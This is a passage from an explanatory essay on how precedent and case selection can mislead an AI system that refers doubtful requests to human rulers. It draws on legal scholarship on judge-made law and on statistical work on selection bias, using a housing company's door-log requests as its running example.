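This is sensible, but how well it works depends on what is in the files. In the earlier example with 100 requests, the manager's record contained 12 refusals, all about tenants who were at home. If she read it before ruling on a sedated tenant, she would learn nothing from it about people who can't be consulted. An AI system could do better than a law library by also showing her similar requests that the AI handled alone.

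Rachlinski reports an experiment in which Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people to decide a libel case about a message on an internet bulletin board. One issue was whether such a board is like a newspaper. Participants who read good things about the defendant's character tended to favour him, and they also changed their answers about the analogy to match. So a ruler's sympathies may affect which earlier cases seem similar, and searching for analogies will not always correct for those sympathies.

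Sherwin calls these practices "partial correctives" and accepts Schauer's central point. She has no data on how well they work.

Rachlinski himself defends courts on the grounds that many of them face the same question, with different facts and different sides asking for help. For example, a consumer might sue over an unfair contract in one court while a business sues to enforce it in another. Appeal judges are further from the emotion of the trial, and lawyers can compare the results and discard the foolish ones. By this reasoning, the US Supreme Court is especially prone to error because it has no court above it and no other court at its level.

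Schauer thinks the Supreme Court might be less exposed to this risk than other courts. It fully decides only about 1% of the cases people bring to it (83 of 7,781 in the term that began in 2003), so it can look for suitable ones. Both views may be right, since choosing a typical case helps prevent a mistake and having other courts helps correct one.

The housing company's manager has neither advantage. She rules on whatever arrives, and once she has ruled, the AI stops asking. Nobody else will consider the question unless the designer arranges it. Having a second person rule on the same request would catch some errors, but both people would see the same unusual facts. Giving the second person a different request that raises the same question would be better.

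Comparing cases can greatly change how people judge them. Rachlinski describes a study by Cass Sunstein and colleagues in which people set punitive damages for a fraud and for an injury from a dangerous product. People who saw only one case awarded more for the fraud, but people who saw both awarded more for the injury. A manager might likewise rule differently on a request if she saw it beside several others, real or invented.

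Rachlinski concludes that neither courts nor legislatures are generally better at making law. His reply and Sherwin's are less reassuring for a referral system than for courts, because both depend on somebody seeing several cases before a rule becomes fixed. A system that immediately turns each ruling into a precedent doesn't allow this.

### When a court bends a rule to spare somebody

The judges Schauer describes are wrong about what other cases are like. In Shahshahani's *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (2021), the court knows exactly what other cases are like but may still make a bad rule because it also cares about the person in front of it.

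Shahshahani separates three meanings of a "hard" case. A case may involve a special hardship, meaning a relevant fact that the rule can't take into account. It may be important, meaning the court cares a lot about who wins. Or it may be close to the line between winning and losing.

*Garcia v. Google* is an example of special hardship. Cindy Lee Garcia had a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. The filmmakers later dubbed over her lines to insult Muhammad, and she received death threats. She argued that she owned the copyright in her performance and that YouTube should remove the trailer. Copyright law does not take death threats into account, and films would be very hard to manage if every actor owned such a copyright. A panel of appeal judges ruled for her anyway in 2014. A larger group of judges from the same court reversed the decision a year later.

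We can apply the model to door logs. Suppose the company keeps them for 100 days, relatives ask for anything from 0 to 100 days of logs, and the manager could score each relative's need from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the company ought to release a log whenever the need score exceeds the number of days requested. The AI can count days but can't check a relative's story, so its rule must be a limit on days alone. If all combinations of need and days are equally likely, the best limit is 50 days, which gives the right answer in 75% of requests. A limit of 60 is right in 74%, and a limit of 80 in 66%.

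Now the daughter asks for 80 days, and her need scores 90. She should have the log, but the best limit would deny it to her. In the model, the court can help only by raising the limit to 80. Let x be the number of days requested and *e* the importance of the case, measured by how many days the court would move the limit to get this one result right. It will bend the rule if

*e* > |x − 50|.

If *e* is 25, the court refuses the daughter, because helping her would move the limit by 30 days, but it would help a relative with the same need who asked for 60 days. If *e* is 40, the court helps both.

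Important cases are therefore more likely to produce a bad rule. Close cases are too, but they do less damage because a small change to the limit is enough to reach the right result. The court leaves the rule alone if the best limit already gives that result, or if reaching it would move the limit too far. When the rule can depend on every relevant fact, the court never has to choose between a fair result and a good rule. In Shahshahani's main example, importance is spread evenly between 0 and the equivalent of 50 days here. The court then moves the limit in one case out of six, by 12.5 days on average.

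The same hardship can recur throughout a field of law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but courts have interpreted it almost entirely in cases where a defendant wants to exclude incriminating evidence. A ruling in favour of privacy may then free a guilty person. Shahshahani argues that judges' reluctance to free guilty people has weakened everybody's rights. The rule that people lose protection for what they tell others came from cases about suspects who had confided in informants, and courts later applied it to bank records. A manager who heard about door logs only when they had exposed a thief might gradually weaken everyone's privacy in the same way.

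The remedy depends on which of Schauer and Shahshahani's explanations applies. If the ruler is mistaken about what other cases are like, showing her more of them should help. If she bends the rule out of sympathy, she needs a way to help the person without changing the rule.

### When somebody else picks the case

Shahshahani finds that a litigator who picks cases to suit her own aims can improve the law. In the main version of the model, she sees one randomly drawn case and can bring it or pass. If she passes, the court makes the rule in the next random case. On average, the resulting rule is closer to the best one than it would be without her, however extreme her views. This is because she cares only about the rule, so she passes over many of the cases in which sympathy would lead the court to distort it.

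Her influence is less benign if she can keep waiting. In a simpler version, each case sets the limit at the number of days requested, so a request for 30 days produces a limit of 30. With a random case, the limit misses the best one by 25 days on average. A litigator who wants a limit of 80 reduces the average miss to about 24 days if she can pass once, mainly by rejecting cases that would have set a very low limit. If she can pass as often as she likes, she gets a limit close to 80, which misses by 30 days. Unlimited passes produce a worse limit than a random case does on average if her preferred limit is more than 25 days from the best one.

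This result is theoretical and compares her choice with letting one random case settle the law for good. It suggests that a company or campaigning group can usefully propose cases, but that nobody should be able to hold a question back until the perfect test case appears.

### One request and four possible rulings

The court in Shahshahani's model can help only by changing the rule. A human ruler can have more options if the designer makes the AI treat each one differently. Suppose the daughter's request for 80 days of logs reaches the manager and no precedent sets a limit. The manager has spoken to the hospital and seen bank statements showing money disappearing since the carer started work 80 days ago. She wants to release the logs, but she suspects that 50 days would be about right for relatives in general.

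She could rule narrowly by releasing the log and recording the facts that her ruling depends on: the tenant can't be consulted, she has checked the evidence of theft herself, and the request goes back only to the carer's first day. The AI could then treat a request the same way if all of these facts are present, but it should ask about any other request for 80 days. This works only if the AI checks the conditions. A system that retrieves past cases by text similarity, as Chen and Zhang's does, might retrieve her ruling whenever a relative mentions a carer and a long log.

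Narrow rulings also leave many questions open. Schauer and Zeckhauser report a simulation in which an earlier ruling settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side on every relevant feature. After 100 rulings, fewer than 2% of new cases remained open if one feature mattered, compared with over 20% for two features, almost half for three, and nearly 100% for ten. If the manager lists ten conditions in every ruling, she will have to answer nearly every new request herself.

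The manager's second option is to make an exception that sets no precedent. She gives the daughter the log and marks the ruling so that the AI will not apply it to anyone else. The Supreme Court tried something similar in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, when it wrote, "Our consideration is limited to the present circumstances." Shahshahani sees a similar value in equity, the part of the law that lets judges relax strict rules. Equity spares the parties hardship and also keeps judges from bending the rule itself to help them.

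The AI should learn nothing about the limit from an exception, so the designer must keep exceptions out of both the precedents and later training data. Leaving out only the manager's reasons would not be enough. A court that gives no reasons makes little law, but an AI that learns from outcomes may treat an unexplained approval as a precedent with no conditions. Somebody should still count the exceptions. If the manager makes one every week, the rule probably needs to change, and it is harming relatives who never reach her.

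The manager could also delay ruling until she has ten requests for long logs to compare. Schauer recommends delay when a court has seen too few examples. The AI would learn only that the question is still open and that it must keep asking. In the meantime, not sending the log has the same effect as refusing the daughter's request, but the AI must not record it as a refusal on the merits. The company must also save the log, since it would normally delete the oldest entries in 20 days. Delay helps less if all ten requests arrive through the same complaint form, or if the manager still interprets them in light of the daughter's story.

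Finally, she could accept a harsh result to keep a good rule. She would set the limit at 50 days and refuse the daughter's request. The House of Lords made this kind of choice in 1837, in *Hodgens v. Hodgens*. A lower court had made a wealthy wife pay for her children's upkeep so that they would not be destitute, although the law did not require this of her while their father was alive. The Lords reversed the decision, and one of them said he hoped she would support the children anyway.

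The AI would learn a clear limit that doesn't change in response to a sympathetic story. The manager should write down the number, because if she records only the refusal, the AI may conclude that relatives can't have 40 days either. This choice makes sense only if she has good reason to believe that 50 days is the right limit. In Schauer's account, one unusual request is a poor basis for that belief, so she might hurt the daughter to protect a limit that is only a guess.

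The exception seems best for this request. It helps the daughter without committing the company to a limit that the manager has little evidence for. The manager can set one after seeing more requests, and if several relatives bring evidence that staff can check, she should replace the exceptions with a narrow rule. A harsh refusal would be easier to justify if exceptions could not be contained, for example because relatives shared the stories that had worked and the manager could no longer tell which were true.

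## Tracking how each ruling changes which cases come next

When the housing company's manager rules on the daughter's request, she changes how the AI treats the next relative who asks, and she may also change which relatives ask. Some people stop asking once they know the answer, others ask for something slightly different, and a few fight the ruling. The cases that reach human rulers in a system's second year therefore depend partly on the rulings from its first. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether this feedback makes rules better or worse.

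### Why bad rules might correct themselves

In the optimistic theory, which Rubin and Priest proposed in 1977, people take inefficient rules to court more often than efficient ones. Judges therefore get more chances to replace bad rules than good ones, so the law should improve even if the judges aren't trying to improve it.

Suppose 100 towns each follow one of two rules for the same kind of dispute, and 50 follow the good rule while 50 follow the bad one. Each year, somebody goes to court in 10% of the towns with the good rule and in 30% of the towns with the bad rule. The judges don't know which rule is better, so they toss a coin. In the first year, 2.5 towns on average switch from the good rule to the bad one and 7.5 switch the other way, which leaves 55 towns with the good rule. That number keeps rising toward 75, where the switches in each direction balance.

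Coin-tossing judges therefore end up with the good rule in three-quarters of the towns. They don't reach 100 because people sometimes challenge the good rule too, and it sometimes loses. (In Rubin's case with repeat players on both sides, nobody litigates the good rule, so every town would eventually adopt it.)

Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, worked out where the balance falls when judges have preferences of their own. Let *b* be the share of judges who prefer the bad rule, and let *n*_B and *n*_G be the rates at which the bad and good rules go to court. The share of towns with the good rule settles at

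(1 − *b*) × *n*_B / [(1 − *b*) × *n*_B + *b* × *n*_G].

With the rates above and evenly divided judges, this is 75%. If three-quarters of the judges prefer the bad rule, it falls to 50%, and if nine-tenths do, to 25%. Selection can thus offset a good deal of bias, but not an unlimited amount. In this formula, respect for precedent changes only how fast the towns reach the final mixture. If judges follow the existing rule four times out of five, the towns take five times as long to get there, provided that people still go to court as often.

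Miceli also found that people may litigate the better rule more often, which weakens the theory. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, so people take more care and have fewer accidents. But victims are also more likely to win, so a larger share of accidents ends in a trial. Suppose a town has 10 accidents and 6 trials a year under strict liability. If those who cause accidents normally pay nothing, it has 20 accidents and 4 trials, brought by victims hoping a judge will depart from the rule. At $50,000 per accident and $10,000 per trial, strict liability costs the town $560,000 and the alternative costs $1,040,000. Strict liability is still much the better rule even if the extra care costs $100,000. Yet people litigate it more often, so with evenly divided judges only 40% of towns would end up with it.

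The same could happen to a company that counts complaints. If tenants can win compensation when the AI wrongly discloses their records, they will complain more than tenants who can win nothing. A designer who took more complaints to mean a worse rule might scrap the rule that protects people better.

### When people adapt to a rule

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield raised a more basic objection in 1992, that people adjust their conduct to the rule in force, and courts hear only from those who still act in ways the rule covers. According to the summary of her argument in Rubin's *Judge Made Law* (1998), judges see a biased sample of cases that depends on the existing rules, so they cannot move the law towards efficiency even if they want to.

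Suppose a rule requires every workshop to fit a guard to its saws. For 90 workshops out of 100, a guard costs $100, so they fit one and stay out of court. The other 10 have old machines, for which a guard would cost $5,000, so they risk going without, and injured workers sue them. A judge who wants the best rule hears only those ten cases. Because she never sees the other 90 workshops, she may conclude that the rule is too expensive and abolish it, even though it works well almost everywhere.

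"Cannot" seems too strong. The injured workers' lawyers have a strong reason to mention the 90 workshops that fitted a guard cheaply, and a judge can ask for evidence about them. But a referral system often has no opposing lawyer. If the AI or a single user describes the case, nobody is responsible for telling the human ruler about people who changed their behaviour and never came before the ruler.

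Adaptation can also protect a bad rule. In the earlier example, the manager would have approved 70 of 100 requests for door logs, but the AI learned from 12 complaints to refuse them all. Suppose relatives hear about this. Of the 70 with a good case, 63 stop asking and go to the police or a lawyer instead. Of the other 30, only 12 give up, because many of the rest have already asked the tenant, who said no, and have nowhere else to turn. The next year, the company receives 25 requests, and the manager would approve only 7.

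If she checked the AI's refusals at this point, she would agree with 18 out of 25, or 72%, compared with 30% of the original 100. The rule is as bad as it was, but most of the people it treated badly have left. Even a random audit of the requests that still arrive would miss the 63 relatives who gave up. The docket could therefore match the target population exactly without showing the damage, because the ruling has changed that population.

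Permissive rulings have the opposite effect. If the AI grants every request, relatives with weaker reasons may begin to ask. The manager would then see the quality of requests fall and might think the AI had been too generous from the start. To interpret either trend, she needs to know what people asked for before she ruled.

### Changing good rules and keeping bad ones

Every precise rule gives the wrong result in some cases. A speed limit, for example, holds back a skilled driver in perfect conditions and lets a poor driver go too fast in bad ones. Because courts hear mainly about such cases, Schauer expects them to keep changing rules that don't need to be changed.

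Suppose the AI applies a rule to 10,000 requests and is right in 9,900. People contest half of the 100 mistakes and 10 of the correct decisions, so the human ruler hears 60 cases and finds the AI wrong in 83% of them. She writes a new rule that fixes all 100 mistakes but creates 300 new ones. If people contest decisions at the same rates, she now hears 160 cases and finds the AI wrong in 94%. Both percentages look terrible, even though the first rule was right 99% of the time. The number of successful challenges per 10,000 decisions is more useful because it tripled, from 50 to 150, as the number of mistakes did.

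That comparison works only while people keep contesting mistakes. Schauer also argues that a clear ruling discourages people from contesting it, even if it is wrong. As in Priest and Klein's model, people tend to settle or drop a case when they can predict the result. A court needs a second case to correct a mistake it made in the first, but its first ruling makes a second case less likely.

The same thing can happen when the AI decides what to refer. Say the manager has set the limit for door logs at 20 days when 50 would be right. The AI is unsure only about requests within two days of the limit, so it refers those and decides the rest alone. The manager approves a request for 22 days, then one for 24, and needs 15 rulings to reach 50. Meanwhile, the AI confidently refuses every request for 40 days, although referring one of them would have exposed most of the error at once.

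Schauer accepts that courts can correct a bad rule from its edges in this way, and that repeat players have a reason to challenge even a clear rule that hurts them. But he expects the corrections to lag behind the mistakes, and each correction rests on a single case that may be as unusual as the first. By the time a court corrects an error, the error may have influenced other decisions. In an AI system, it may also have entered the training data or the instructions for staff.

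Schauer's second argument is that bad rules stay out of court, which seems to contradict Rubin's argument that they keep coming back. Which happens depends largely on the challenger's chance of winning. In the earlier example about a factory's soot, a 50% chance of changing the rule was worth $20,000 to the two sides together. A 2% chance would be worth only $800, less than the cost of a trial. So strong precedent, which only slows improvement in Miceli's formula, can also stop people from bringing the cases that improvement depends on. A user who receives a refusal with a precedent attached may well think an appeal is pointless.

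Rules can also drift over the years without any judge intending it. Hylton's *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (2005) models how the law can come to favour the better-informed side over time. Depoorter and Rubin explain that if careless doctors settle and careful ones go to trial, courts learn about medicine mostly from careful doctors' evidence. Even if each ruling is right, the rulings together shift the standard in the doctors' favour.

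### Human rulers who disagree

The examples so far have mostly involved either one human ruler with steady views or judges who toss coins. Real courts have many judges who want different things. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo believed that their eccentricities would balance out and leave the law better than any one of them could make it.

*The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) tested this belief with a model about dog bites. In a simplified version, the dog is either a dangerous pit bull or a peaceful golden retriever, and the victim either kicked it or did nothing. Under the best rule, the owner pays unless the dog is a golden retriever and the victim kicked it. The first case involves a golden retriever that was not kicked. The judge dislikes dogs and rules that owners must always pay.

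Later, somebody kicks a golden retriever and it bites him. A judge who wants the best rule would make an exception for provoked golden retrievers, but one who thinks dogs bite only people who deserve it would make an exception for all provoked dogs, including pit bulls. The broader exception could do more harm than the original rule. Later judges who respect both rulings can't correct the mistake if no other relevant facts remain.

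Changing a rule also takes effort, because a judge has to investigate, write and persuade colleagues. The judge with extreme views is unhappy enough to act, but the moderate judge may decide that a small improvement isn't worth the trouble, in which case only the harmful change happens.

We can see where this leads if three managers at the housing company take turns ruling on door logs. The current limit is 60 days, and the right one is 50. The first manager wants 50, the second wants 20 and the third wants 80, and each will change the limit only if it is more than 15 days from what she wants. The first manager will leave the limit at 60, but either of the others will change it to her own. From then on, each manager will replace any limit that isn't her own, so if requests reach them at random, the limit will be 20, 50 and 80 days about equally often. On average it will be 20 days from the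 right limit, compared with 10 at the start.

Replacing one rule with another in this way is called overruling. Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, find that overruling produces unstable rules that rarely converge to efficient ones. The selection of disputes for litigation doesn't change this result. The law converges if judges who care about efficiency are eager to change it and strongly biased judges are not, but there is no obvious reason to expect judges to differ in this way.

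Their results are more favorable when judges distinguish cases, which means keeping the old precedent but adding a fact that limits its reach, such as whether the victim kicked the dog. Biased judges can abuse this too, but each distinction brings new information into the law, and in the model this improves the rules on average if changing them isn't too difficult. For a company with several human rulers, this is an argument for letting any of them add a relevant fact to a precedent but requiring wider agreement before one of them replaces it. The argument is only theoretical, and it assumes that the added fact matters and isn't an excuse.

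### Saving effort and running out of cases

Rules can also stop improving even when all the judges agree and want the right answer. Baker and Mezzetti (2010), in *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, attribute this to the effort that careful thought takes. In their model, cases lie along a line, and a point on that line separates what the court should allow from what it should forbid. The court doesn't know where that point is, but each case it investigates narrows the range of places it could be.

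Requests for up to 100 days of door logs are an example. The manager has approved a request for 20 days and refused one for 80, so the right limit is somewhere between. When a new request falls in the gap, she can investigate at a cost C and learn the right answer, or she can follow the nearer precedent and risk a mistake with loss L. For a request of 22 days, the precedent at 20 is almost certainly a good guide. For a request of 50 days, following either precedent will be wrong half the time, for an average loss of L/2. A manager who thought only about the present request would therefore never investigate if C were more than L/2. This is the same threshold as in the earlier rule for when an AI should ask.

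But an investigation also helps with later requests, because it narrows the gap. Let δ be the weight that the manager gives to the next request relative to the present one. If C is greater than L/2 and all lengths are equally likely, both for the requests and for the right limit, she should stop investigating once the gap has shrunk to this fraction of the whole line:

4 × (1 − δ) × (2C − L) / (δ × L).

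| Cost of investigating, as a share of the loss from a mistake (δ = 0.9) | Gap at which she stops |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | Never stops |
| 60% | About 9 days |
| 80% | About 27 days |
| 100% | About 44 days |
| More than about 163% | Never starts |

The table shows the value of using today's answer as a precedent, which the AI's referral rule left out. With no rulings on record, a question can be worth asking even if it costs one and a half times as much as a mistake. Each new answer is worth less as the record grows, and at some point it may be sensible to accept an imperfect limit. Baker and Mezzetti stress that a court can be right to stop even though it knows that some mistakes remain. However, a company could misuse this result by counting only its own losses in L. If it ignores the harm a wrong disclosure does to the tenant, it will stop asking too soon.

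A court that learns in this way will sometimes treat identical cases differently. Suppose the AI grants requests for up to 40 days and refuses those for over 60 on its own, and asks the manager about the rest. The manager investigates a request for 58 days and approves it. The right limit now lies between 58 and 80, so the AI might reasonably start granting requests for up to 64 days. Somebody who asks for 62 days today would then get the log, although somebody who made the same request last month was refused. The person who was refused has a fair complaint, even though neither the manager nor the AI was careless.

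Baker and Mezzetti assume that cases arrive at random regardless of the law, acknowledging that this leaves out the law's effect on behaviour. Parameswaran (2018), in *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law*, models that effect. In the model, a series of firms disturb their neighbours, and the court doesn't know how much harm this does. The court learns from the cases brought before it, but the firms decide how much to produce in light of its earlier rulings. As the law develops, firms have less reason to do anything that might be illegal. Cases that would resolve the remaining doubts stop reaching the court, so the law settles with some questions unanswered, possibly on the wrong rule.

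Relatives could behave like these firms. Suppose a relative would like 50 days of logs, values each day at 1 point, and thinks the manager is 50% likely to approve. If the manager refuses, she gets nothing, and she counts the long wait for an answer as a loss of 10 points. Asking for 50 days is therefore worth 15 points to her. If the AI will immediately release at most 5 days, worth 5 points, she asks for 50, and the manager gets a useful case. Once the manager has approved a 20-day request, she can have 20 days immediately, worth 20 points, so she takes those and never asks for 50. The ruling was correct, but the manager no longer receives the cases that would have shown where the limit should be.

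This complicates the advice to rule narrowly and leave the rest of the question for later. Waiting is useful only if somebody will bring the next case, and the remaining doubt may discourage people from bringing it. If the manager waits until she has ten requests for long logs, she may find that relatives have learned to ask for short ones. She would then have to seek out the missing cases or settle the question with the evidence she has.

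### A test with building disputes

These theories make different predictions about whether a rule becomes stable, but few researchers have followed one rule long enough to find out. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) did so for the economic loss rule in American construction disputes in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*. They read all 461 state appeal court decisions they could find from 1970 to 2005.

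The rule limits what people can sue for outside their contracts. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in the rain, the owner cannot sue for negligence to recover the cost of reinstalling them, because the loss is only financial, and has to rely on the contract instead. If the water also ruins the furniture, the owner can sue for negligence. Most states recognise this exception and a few others, such as fraud. Some courts have created exceptions that others reject, for instance when the owner has no contract to rely on, and the researchers called these exceptions idiosyncratic.

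Courts applied an exception in 171 of the 461 cases, and 57 of those exceptions were idiosyncratic. Judges made exceptions less and less often until the early 1990s, as one would expect if the law were converging, but then began making them more often. Idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s and rose again over the last decade of the study. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the rule had converged.

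Neighbouring states also ruled differently. Colorado let homeowners sue builders for negligence in circumstances where Utah did not, although construction is much the same in both. Idiosyncratic exceptions were controversial within courts too. Judges dissented in 19% of the cases with these exceptions, compared with 9% of the cases with generally recognised ones.

Selection is less of a problem in this study than in studies that count wins. Niblett and colleagues looked at how courts stated the law, and a court can state its rule accurately even in an unusual case. But their search missed many early cases that did not name the rule, and plaintiffs probably won more of those. Courts may therefore have been more willing to make exceptions in the 1970s than the figures suggest. That would make the early decline steeper, but it would not explain the later rise.

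The results are strong evidence against the idea that judge-made rules reliably converge within a few decades. They are weaker evidence against Rubin and Priest's mechanism, because the researchers could not observe how often people settled under each version of the rule. The lack of convergence is consistent with Miceli's model, which predicts a lasting mixture of rules, but that model alone would not predict a trend that ran one way for twenty years and then reversed. The study also covers only one contested rule in one industry, and the researchers expect less controversial rules to converge faster.

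Niblett and colleagues found that changes in the claims plaintiffs brought explain some of the later rise in exceptions. Plaintiffs who keep losing with one kind of claim can be expected to try another, and some of the new claims succeeded. The courts' earlier rulings thus influenced which cases they heard later, and those cases changed the rule.

### What to log

A file of rulings shows almost none of this. Someone running a referral system also needs to know what people were asking before each ruling, which nobody can reconstruct later, and what they did afterwards. The log should therefore start before the first ruling and include requests that never became formal ones. If the company records only completed requests, it will miss people who tell an AI what they want, hear that the rules forbid it, and leave.

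For the housing company, such a log might contain the following before and after the manager approves a 20-day request and leaves longer ones undecided.

| Relatives asking about door logs, per month | Before the ruling | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for 20 days or less | 30 | 48 |
| Asked for more than 20 days | 40 | 4 |
| Left after the AI explained the rule | 3 | 21 |

If the AI refers every request for more than 20 days, the manager's workload falls from 40 cases a month to 4, and she might think the question is settled. The other rows suggest that 18 people a month now ask for less than they wanted and another 18 give up. To rule out other causes, the company should look at requests the ruling doesn't affect, such as those for parking permits. If these fell just as sharply, the ruling was probably not the reason. The company should also record facts that might separate good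 requests from bad ones, such as whether the tenant could be consulted, because a stable total can hide a change in who is asking. It can keep counts instead of full conversations, since people who decided not to make a request may not want a record of it.

Each decision the AI makes should include the version of the rule in force and the precedents it relied on. The company can then find the person whose request for 62 days came a month too early and reopen it. It can also trace which later decisions depended on a ruling that turned out to be wrong.

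The log should record how many decisions of each kind were made and how many of them people challenged. Without both numbers, nobody can tell a rule that fails in 1% of cases from one that fails in 3%. For each challenge, the log should also show who brought it, which human ruler decided it, and whether she followed the precedent, added a fact to it or replaced it. If a limit moves from 20 days to 80 and back as different managers take turns ruling, that suggests the managers disagree, and more cases will not resolve their disagreement.

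Finally, the log should record why the AI has stopped asking about something. The AI may have a ruling on a very similar case, it may be extending a ruling on a distant one, or the requests may have stopped coming. The manager sees no new cases in any of these situations, but only the first is a good reason to regard the question as closed. Even then, the company should keep counting, because exceptions in the construction cases declined for about twenty years before they began to rise again.

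## Measuring whether the referred cases mislead the AI

A reviewer can tell from a log that relatives have stopped asking for long door logs, but not whether the AI has drawn the wrong rule from past rulings. An unrepresentative set of referred cases is often harmless, so the reviewer also needs to know what makes one dangerous.

Suppose an AI receives 1,000 requests. Of these, 900 are routine, and humans would refuse 9 of them. The other 100 are borderline, and humans would refuse 50. The AI refers 80 of the borderline requests, chosen at random, and none of the routine ones. The human rulers refuse 40 of the 80, or 50%. If they had ruled on all 1,000 requests, they would have refused 59, or 5.9%.

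An AI that pools these rulings treats each one as evidence about requests in general, so it predicts that humans will refuse half of all requests. Under the referral rule described earlier, it would ask humans about every routine request if a mistake is more than twice as bad as asking a question. An AI that also records which requests were borderline avoids this error.

| | Pools the rulings | Records which were borderline | What humans would do |
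|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals among 100 borderline requests | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Refusals among 900 routine requests | 450 | No estimate | 9 |

The AI that keeps records is right about the 20 borderline requests that nobody referred. But it has learned nothing about routine requests. Its 80 rulings would look the same if humans wanted to refuse 300 routine requests instead of 9, so it must rely on its written rules for them.

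### Three conditions for harmless selection

Let X be what the AI records about a case, Y the ruling, and S whether the case was referred (1 if it was, 0 if not). The AI needs to know how Y depends on X across the target population, but it sees Y only when S is 1. This does no harm if

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X).

The equation means that, among requests that look the same on the record, the referred ones receive the same mix of rulings that the others would have received. It holds if S depends only on X. For the AI to learn the right rule for every case, each kind of case must also have some chance of referral, and the AI's model must be flexible enough to represent the rule that humans actually follow.

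*Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) sets out the statistical terms for three kinds of selection. If selection is unrelated to X and Y, the missing rulings are "missing completely at random", and the docket resembles the target population. If selection depends only on X, they are "missing at random", and the docket is unrepresentative but usable. If selection still depends on the ruling after accounting for X, they are "missing not at random", and the equation can fail.

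**Referral depends only on what the AI records.** A designer can often arrange this, because an AI chooses its referrals using information in its own files. The company has to save everything the AI used and make it available when the AI later learns from the rulings. The manager may know more than the AI does, for example because she telephoned the hospital before ruling. This causes no selection problem, because the call did not affect which requests reached her.

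The condition fails when people use unrecorded information to decide what to send up. Suppose 1,000 relatives write plain requests and another 100 mention a family dispute. The manager would refuse 20 of the plain requests (2%) and 40 of those that mention a dispute (40%). Support staff, who speak to the relatives by telephone, forward all 100 letters about disputes but only 25 plain ones, mostly from callers who sounded evasive. The manager refuses 20 of those 25, so the docket shows that she refused 80% of plain requests and 40% of those that mention a dispute. An AI that sees only the letters would conclude that plain requests are more suspicious. Noting each call in the file would have prevented this.

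Complaints break the condition too, because whether somebody complains depends on who found out and how angry they were.

Positivity is the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of referral. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that it often fails when experts choose the cases, because experts don't refer the cases they find easy. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so data on released defendants contain no direct evidence of how they would behave. A model can predict their behavior only by extrapolating from other people.

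Referral thresholds have the same effect, because they leave out the cases in which the AI is confident. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes this problem in a proposed AI design where one component selects which actions the system carries out. If that component wrongly gives an action a low score, the system never tries the action, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the score. According to the paper, making the component's choices more random does not help if it chooses only among candidates above a minimum score. For the same reason, a housing company would gain little by randomising which doubtful requests its AI refers, and it needs to give the requests the AI is confident about some chance of referral.

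**The model is flexible enough.** Suppose the manager would release up to 80 days of door logs when the tenant is out of reach but only 10 when the tenant is at home. An AI that can learn a separate limit for each situation will find both, whatever the mix of cases in the docket. If it can learn only one limit, the best compromise depends on that mix.

If requests for anything from 0 to 100 days are equally common and 70% of the docket concerns tenants at home, the single limit that best fits the docket is 10 days. But if 70% of the tenants in the target population are out of reach, that limit is wrong for 49% of the population's requests, while a limit of 80 days would be wrong for only 21%.

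Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, proved a general version of this for kernel ridge regression, a common method for fitting curves. If the method can represent the true pattern, the mix of training cases does not change the rule it eventually learns. If it cannot, more data brings it closer to the best approximation for the training cases, which may be a poor approximation for the cases people later use it on.

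Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, went further for models with a fixed set of parameters. They showed that when such a model can represent the truth, ordinary training on the unrepresentative cases is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor. They believe today's large models come close to meeting this condition. Gogolashvili and colleagues are more cautious, because even very flexible models can fail if they rely on patterns being smooth and the true pattern has sudden jumps. Human rules often have such jumps, for instance at an eighteenth birthday.

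Both proofs assume that selection depends only on X, and a flexible model doesn't help if that assumption is false. They also apply only when there is enough data. If half of all requests are of one kind and humans would refuse half of those, the refusal rate in just 10 rulings on that kind will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. With 500 rulings, it would be off by about 2.

### Selective labels

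Much of the evidence on selection comes from problems in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. Himabindu Lakkaraju, who also worked on the "unknown unknowns" study described earlier, formalised this problem with four colleagues in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the answer a model learns to predict, and in these problems only some people have one. Medical researchers had already studied a closely related problem, verification bias, for decades.

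*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, explains that if judges also respond to unrecorded details, such as a defendant's manner in court, we cannot assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five ways of filling in the missing outcomes and notes that all such methods depend on unverifiable assumptions.

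Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution, called contraction, which uses differences between judges. The most lenient judge releases many people whom other judges would have jailed, so researchers can see how those people behaved. They can then use a model to select which of these people to jail until it is as strict as a harsher judge, and compare the results. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, and it provides no information about defendants whom every judge would jail.

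Ordinary tests can miss the damage that selection does. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Researchers can see whether a child was later placed outside the home only if staff investigated the call. The team built a partly artificial version of the data in which staff confidently and correctly dismissed many calls. A model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, but only tests that included the dismissed calls revealed this. In the real data, the model mostly agreed with the staff about calls they confidently dismissed, so selection had probably done little harm there.

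### Heart patients whom nobody tested

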